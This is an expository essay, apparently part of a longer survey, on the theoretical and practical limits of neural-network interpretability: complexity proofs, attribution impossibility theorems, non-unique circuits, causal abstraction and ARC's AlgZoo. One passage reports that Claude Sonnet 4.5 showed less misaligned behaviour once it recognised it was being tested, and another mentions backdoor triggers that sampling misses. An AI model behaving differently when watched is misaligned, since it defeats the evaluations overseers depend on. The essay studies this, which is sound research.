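Whether a model is essentially opaque under Humphreys's definition depends on which of its elements are relevant. Humphreys accepts that one reader may need a step in a mathematical proof that another finds trivial. If every multiplication is relevant, all large models are essentially opaque to people and always will be. But if the relevant elements are the 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit that closes quotation marks, a person can know them all. The three-step test therefore has to start from a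 particular question about the model, narrower than "Why is this network opaque?"

*Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that Humphreys's definition allows opacity to come in degrees, so it can cover obstacles that are only partly removed. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to accounts that attribute all opacity to the knower's limitations, and argues that some opacity in machine learning has another source. Proofs of computational hardness give his argument some support, because they apply to any method, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

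### What the hardness proofs establish

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, checking that ten guests at a party all know one another requires asking about only 45 pairs. But a party of 100 guests contains about 17 trillion groups of ten, and there may be no quick way to find one whose members all know one another.

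A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is unproven. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to questions about individual decisions. It compared decision trees (in a slightly generalised form), linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "fast" means a tractable algorithm exists.

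| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | As hard as NP-complete problems, with yes and no exchanged |
| Does some set of at most $k$ inputs guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Fast | Believed to be harder than NP |
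| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others lead to acceptance? | Fast | Hard to count exactly | Hard to count exactly |

A linear model makes the first question easy because each input has a fixed effect. Suppose a lender accepts anyone for whom $3a + 2b + 2c + d \geq 4$, and an applicant has all four attributes, for a score of 8. Removing the attribute with the largest weight leaves 5, and removing the next largest leaves 3, so reversing the decision takes two changes. In a neural network, the effect of one input may depend on all the others, so there is no fixed ranking of inputs to follow.

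The proofs for neural networks use the fact that a network can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "and", while $\max(0,\, 1 - x)$ computes "not". A method that answered these questions quickly for every network would therefore also quickly solve any logic puzzle encoded as a network.

Some questions about decision trees are also hard to answer. A person can follow a small tree from top to bottom, but it is NP-complete to find the smallest set of input values that guarantees a tree's decision. A model that is transparent in Lipton's sense of being simulatable can still be hard to explain briefly.

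Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied circuits instead of inputs. They asked for the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one input or on every input, and proved that both versions are NP-hard. One of their proofs turns the party problem into a four-layer network, with a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair who know each other and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of

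$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons exactly when $k$ guests all know one another. For ten guests, that is 57 neurons. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could also solve the party problem quickly. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that even approximate answers are infeasible in general.

The two papers' results rule out a fast method that can explain every network, but neither paper proves that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and call for work on what makes models hard to interpret in practice. Software routinely solves large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, so it is reasonable to hope that trained networks also have structure that makes them easier to explain, but nobody has shown this for large models.

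Considering only realistic inputs does not necessarily help. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines what happens when a second model decides which inputs count as realistic. If that second model is a neural network, questions that were easy to answer about a decision tree can become as hard as the same questions about a neural network.

Accepting a less exact answer helps more. ACDC can search for circuits in practice because it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one. Similarly, an analyst can estimate the share of cases that a network accepts by running it on 10,000 random cases. The margin of error is about one percentage point, however many inputs the network has.

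This is consistent with a further result from Barceló and colleagues, who showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number of accepted cases to within a chosen percentage of the true number for every neural network. If a network accepts exactly one of $2^{50}$ cases, random sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. The error is tiny as a share of all cases, but an analyst looking for a backdoor would miss it if that one case were its trigger.

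### Attribution scores that fit opposite behaviours

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution scores cannot reliably answer this kind of question. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each score depends only on that input's own function.
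- The model could be any member of a class that includes functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the analyst is asking about.

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meets the first condition. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant's income is 3 units and the baseline is 0. Model A's score is twice the income. Model B's score rises to 7 at an income of 2, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 6 for this applicant, so by completeness both attributions must be 6. A slightly higher income would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B.

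In general, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. Anyone who relies on the attribution alone therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when a higher income lowers the score, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time when a higher income raises it, so its guarantees are no better than those of a biased coin.

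Like the hardness results, this theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but were no better than guessing on images.

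Perfectly calculated Shapley values would have the same weakness, so no step of the test removes it. But the limit applies to one kind of summary, and the analyst can easily answer the applicant's question by entering 20 slightly different incomes and seeing what the model does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. It takes far more computation when many inputs change together, since ten values for each of 20 inputs make $10^{20}$ combinations.

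*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, which arises when inputs are closely related. Suppose two equally accurate models use monthly and annual income, but one relies more on the first and the other on the second. A complete ranking has to put one input higher, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes between them and is not stable. This matters to someone who wants a ranking that still holds after retraining, but not to an analyst who only wants to explain one finished model.

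### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An analyst with full access can still find more than one explanation that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

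The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In repeat experiments with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one interpretation either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

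These counts probably overstate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation has few cases to match, even though the experimenters added some noise. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Some of the circuits may also be compatible. If a network contains two routes to the same answer, each is a sufficient circuit, and a full explanation would include both.

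Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is a fair answer for an engineer fixing a fault, but less satisfactory for an auditor checking whether a model represents a user's politics, because two explanations might match on every test so far and still differ on whether it does.

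The algorithm-matching experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The task was sentence completion. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, one variable records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name, and the answer is the other name.

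To test the algorithm, the analyst trains a reversible map from a layer's activations to new variables, one part of which represents the order of the names. The analyst replaces that part with its value from another sentence, maps the result back to activations and runs the rest of the network. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's answer does when the analyst makes the same change to its variable for name order.

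Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
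- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends largely on the second assumption, that activations identify the input uniquely. If they do, a powerful enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer and produce activations that lead to it. The match then exists even if the network works in a completely different way.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. Complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

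When the researchers tested the maps on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, the match was poor, so an analyst can expose some false matches by testing on new kinds of input. Using only linear maps also helps, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. The absence of known cases is limited evidence, since most searches have used linear maps.

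More data can help reveal a false match, but a larger budget on its own makes one easier to produce, because it allows a more powerful map. The theorem shows that a perfect match is uninformative unless the analyst has restricted the map or tested it on inputs unlike those used to train it. It does not show that networks lack a definite mechanism.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

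People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, as proof that nobody can interpret neural networks. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof depends on programs that may run forever.

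An analyst can find out whether a fixed network with a finite set of possible inputs ever outputs 7 by running it on every input. This search always finishes, and with 30 yes-or-no features it takes about a billion runs, or 12 days at 1,000 runs per second. The same method can answer all the questions that Barceló and colleagues studied, however long it takes.

Checking every possible input is impractical for a language model. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{4,699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, and a thousandfold larger budget would make no noticeable difference. But the obstacle is the size of the search, and an analyst may be able to avoid that search by using the network's structure. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write and run programs with unlimited time and memory. Even then, it rules out only a single method that works for every such system, so an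 analyst may still be able to prove something about a particular one.

### Sorting the obstacles

In the table, "mixed" means that resources would remove part of the obstacle, while the rest would remain or is still unsettled.

| Obstacle | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights or code | Practical | Disclosure removes it. |
| Missing training data | Practical | A copy removes it, if the developer kept one. |
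| Describing millions of neurons or features | Practical | Language models can do most of the labour, though researchers dispute how complete the descriptions are. |
| Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples | Mixed | A larger budget pays for more retraining, but there are too many groups of examples to test, and results vary with the seed. |
| Explaining why training produced these weights | Mixed | Full records let an analyst repeat the run, but there may be no short explanation of its details. |
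| Choosing the inputs to examine | Mixed | More text fills known gaps, but no affordable sample covers every possible input. |
| Dictionaries that differ between seeds | Mixed | More runs show which entries recur, but not which way of dividing the same information is right. |
| Activations that a dictionary cannot reconstruct | Mixed | Larger dictionaries reduce the error. The predicted minimum applies only to current designs. |
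| Finding the smallest sufficient circuit | Mixed | No fast method works for every network, under a standard conjecture, but trained networks may be easier. |
| Several explanations that pass the same tests | Mixed | Stricter tests and more varied inputs rule some out, but more than one may remain. |
| Unknown success rates on behaviours that nobody planted | Mixed | More varied benchmarks help, but someone planted every behaviour in them. |
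| Choosing a baseline | In principle | The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. The analyst can state the choice. |
| Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients alone to predict the effect of a change | In principle | Models that behave in opposite ways can have the same scores. Querying the model directly avoids the problem. |
| Confirming an algorithm with an unrestricted map | In principle | Under the theorem's assumptions, a match always exists. |
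| Giving a short, complete explanation of a decision with thousands of small causes | In principle | Any account short enough to hold in mind leaves most of the causes out. |

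## Why small, fully open models still lack a general method

A small network trained on an invented task avoids all three practical barriers, because the researcher made the data, has every weight and can repeat the training in minutes. If such a network is still hard to explain, the reason must be something else, such as a missing idea or a limit in principle.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

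The modular addition network, which treats numbers as angles, is the best-known success. Neel Nanda and others worked out its method in 2023. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

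It then gives each possible answer a score that is highest when the answer's angle matches the sum.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and others found that similar networks can learn a different method, which averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint between 7 and 8 is at 225°, and doubling that gives 450° again. The method fails for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can avoid this by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

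In both cases, people reached the explanation by studying the networks and recognising the trigonometry. Someone who knew only the first explanation could easily have applied it by mistake to a network that worked the second way. A general method would take any trained network and return an explanation and a measure of its completeness, without anyone having to guess the algorithm first.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

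One way to measure an explanation of a network is by how much it shortens a proof that the network works. Jason Gross and others tried this in 2024 with a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work, describes the results in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024).

Each proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy for the transformer. The longest checked every input, which for a network that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 would mean $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, cases. The shortest guaranteed only an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave a better guarantee for their length. Analysts can use this to compare explanations, because understanding the mechanism lets them rule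 out many errors at once.

ARC doubts that this will work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interfere with one another. Suppose the main mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and ten other parts each raise or lower that lead by 1. Unless the proof establishes how those ten parts are related, it has to allow for all ten lowering the lead together, to −5, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins. But if the ten parts behave like independent coin tosses, the right answer wins about 95% of the time.

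### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the best guess unless someone finds a pattern. Because a new pattern can change the conclusion, a heuristic explanation gives an estimate, not a guarantee. For the transformer that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the minimums the proofs established.

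ARC measures how good such an explanation is with surprise accounting. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs.

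| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

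The last row explains everything because the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true. The third row improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final explanation depends on it, so an analyst who kept only the observations that immediately helped much might have stopped there.

By this measure, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, even a long table of those facts can be a complete explanation. However, the number of bits depends on which alternatives the analyst considers possible, and there is no standard list of alternatives for a trained network. Noticing the final OR counts as 1 bit of surprise if the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, but 2 bits if there were four equally likely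 kinds of gate.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A general method can find complete explanations only if they exist. ARC expects them to, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

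The circuits take $3n$ bits and output $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. If $n = 10$, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. A random output ends in ten zeros about once in 1,024 times, so a typical circuit should produce about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of producing none is roughly

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

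or about $10^{-445}$ for $n = 10$. A circuit that inverts every bit does have the property, but for an obvious reason.

The conjecture is that a single fast program can recognise all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short piece of advice about the circuit's structure. For every circuit with the property, some advice must make the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement in a very broad class has a short, quickly checkable proof. Most computer scientists doubt that. Allowing some mistakes on random circuits makes the claim much weaker.

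To refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that every fast checking program fails, either by missing some circuit with the property or by accepting too many random ones. One baffling circuit would not be enough, because someone could write a checking program that recognised it. ARC's Eric Neyman points out that the proof need not identify any particular circuit. The conjecture also assumes that the property is rare in random circuits. Neyman's colleague Jacob Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common.

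ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. A proof would be of limited help to an analyst, because it would show that good advice exists for these circuits but not how to find it, and it would not directly cover trained networks. ARC also does not require that a person be able to understand the explanation.

### AlgZoo

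ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks process the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
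| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For these models, ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy deduced from its weights, rather than extrapolated from test examples. ARC judges the estimate either by surprise accounting or by whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

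The smallest model has to find the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. Its two hidden neurons end up as $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0,\, x_0 - x_1)$. For the list 3, 5, they are 2 and 0, which selects the first position. For 5, 3, they are 0 and 2, which selects the second.

The trained version does nearly the same thing. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region the output is a weighted difference of the two numbers. The model is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model fails when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

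The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the easy regions and 22 for the close match in the other two regions. That is plausibly about as much optimisation as training applied, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible. In the 432-weight model, 16 neurons can each be on or off at 10 steps, which gives up to $2^{160}$ patterns, although many can never occur. An explanation that listed the regions would also be far longer than the weights. For the 32-weight model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to full understanding.

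In the largest of the three models, ARC looked for features. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task because the smallest of them is the second-largest number in the list. For the list 4, 9, 7, they are 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest is 7. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate.

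The trained model has 11 other neurons, most of them densely connected, and ARC could not match most of its neurons to those of the hand-built version. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors are larger for more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the model's accuracy based on its weights. It is hard to do better than sampling for this model, because 10,000 runs take only about 29 million multiplications and give the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points.

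Volunteers have since taken up the problem. One found that the final activations of four neurons closely fit a simple formula based on the largest number, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden state moves in a spiral whose angle indicates a position in the list. Setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raised the model's accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. These are advances, but they rely partly on patterns measured by running the model, and ARC's test requires deducing them from the weights.

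ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC made outperforming random sampling its main goal in 2025. ARC now has a method that estimates the average output of a plain layered network more efficiently than sampling does, by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. The method is guaranteed to be efficient only on average over random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for. An ARC staff member who set out its plans admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

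One reason for caution about these results is ARC's unusually strict standard. An analyst could know what every neuron in the 432-weight model does and still fail to calculate the model's accuracy efficiently. The model may also be hard to read because it is small. ARC's readable version needed 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16. This explanation would fit Cammarata's finding that neurons in smaller image networks cover broader concepts. Difficulty may therefore not simply increase with size.

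### Whether a general method is needed

The strongest case for a general method is that testers are unlikely ever to see a catastrophic failure that happens once in a billion uses. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the weights, even if no test has ever produced one, and then train the model to reduce it. This kind of calculation works for the 10-weight model, but at 432 weights nobody can yet match ordinary sampling this way, even for mistakes that occur about once in 20 runs. Even if ARC succeeds, the result would be an estimate that could prove wrong if someone discovered new structure in the network, because ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks.

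Complete reverse-engineering is no longer the main aim of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for choosing a concrete task, trying the simplest methods first and judging them by whether they solve the task. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, with only a partial understanding of the model.

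That result was useful and didn't require a complete explanation of the model. But the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. A partial method can reveal a problem without showing how much of it remains, and a guarantee requires knowing that. DeepMind accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and calls it one bet among several.

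The two programmes also disagree about whether small models are worth studying. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that toy models differ so much from the most capable models that researchers may end up studying quirks. ARC replies, in effect, that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand large language models fully should be able to explain AlgZoo's models first. DeepMind's objection is a good reason not to assume that a successful explanation of a toy model will carry over to more capable ones. It is a weaker reason to dismiss ARC's failures, because a method meant for every network has to work on the quirky ones too, though a team that has stopped looking for such a method can reasonably ignore those failures.

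In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team expects understanding to build up from small models to larger ones. The essay's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 for a simple language task used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The team's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

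Partial findings have also been useful in engineering. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with helping people design better language models of another type. But this usefulness does not show that partial findings will eventually combine into a full explanation. In the 432-weight model, researchers could describe five neurons quite precisely but still could not calculate the whole model's accuracy. Findings about the parts of the modular addition network did combine into a full explanation, because a single formula connected them.

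Others think full understanding is unattainable. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said in an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He thought the reasons were fundamental, although people could find interesting clues. He hoped instead to build AI whose process for reaching an answer breaks down into interpretable parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may be impossible to explain briefly enough for a person to grasp.

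A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that to answer even one question about a network with certainty, an analyst has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer. This argument fits the small models better than one based on size, which cannot explain why a model with only 432 weights is hard to interpret. The 11 remaining neurons in ARC's model pose this problem.

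Cryptography suggests a further limit. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, fast methods could not recover its structure from the finished weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it, so even a general method might need access to the training process. However, ordinary training is not designed to scramble networks, and nobody has shown that it does so by accident.

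A general method may still be possible. The hardness proofs concern worst-case networks, and ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding huge ones. Its challenge is a fairly direct test. A successful method would have to match random sampling on the 432-weight model, on altered versions of it, and preferably on five others that ARC trained with the same design and different seeds. An explanation worked out by hand for the first model would probably fail on the rest.
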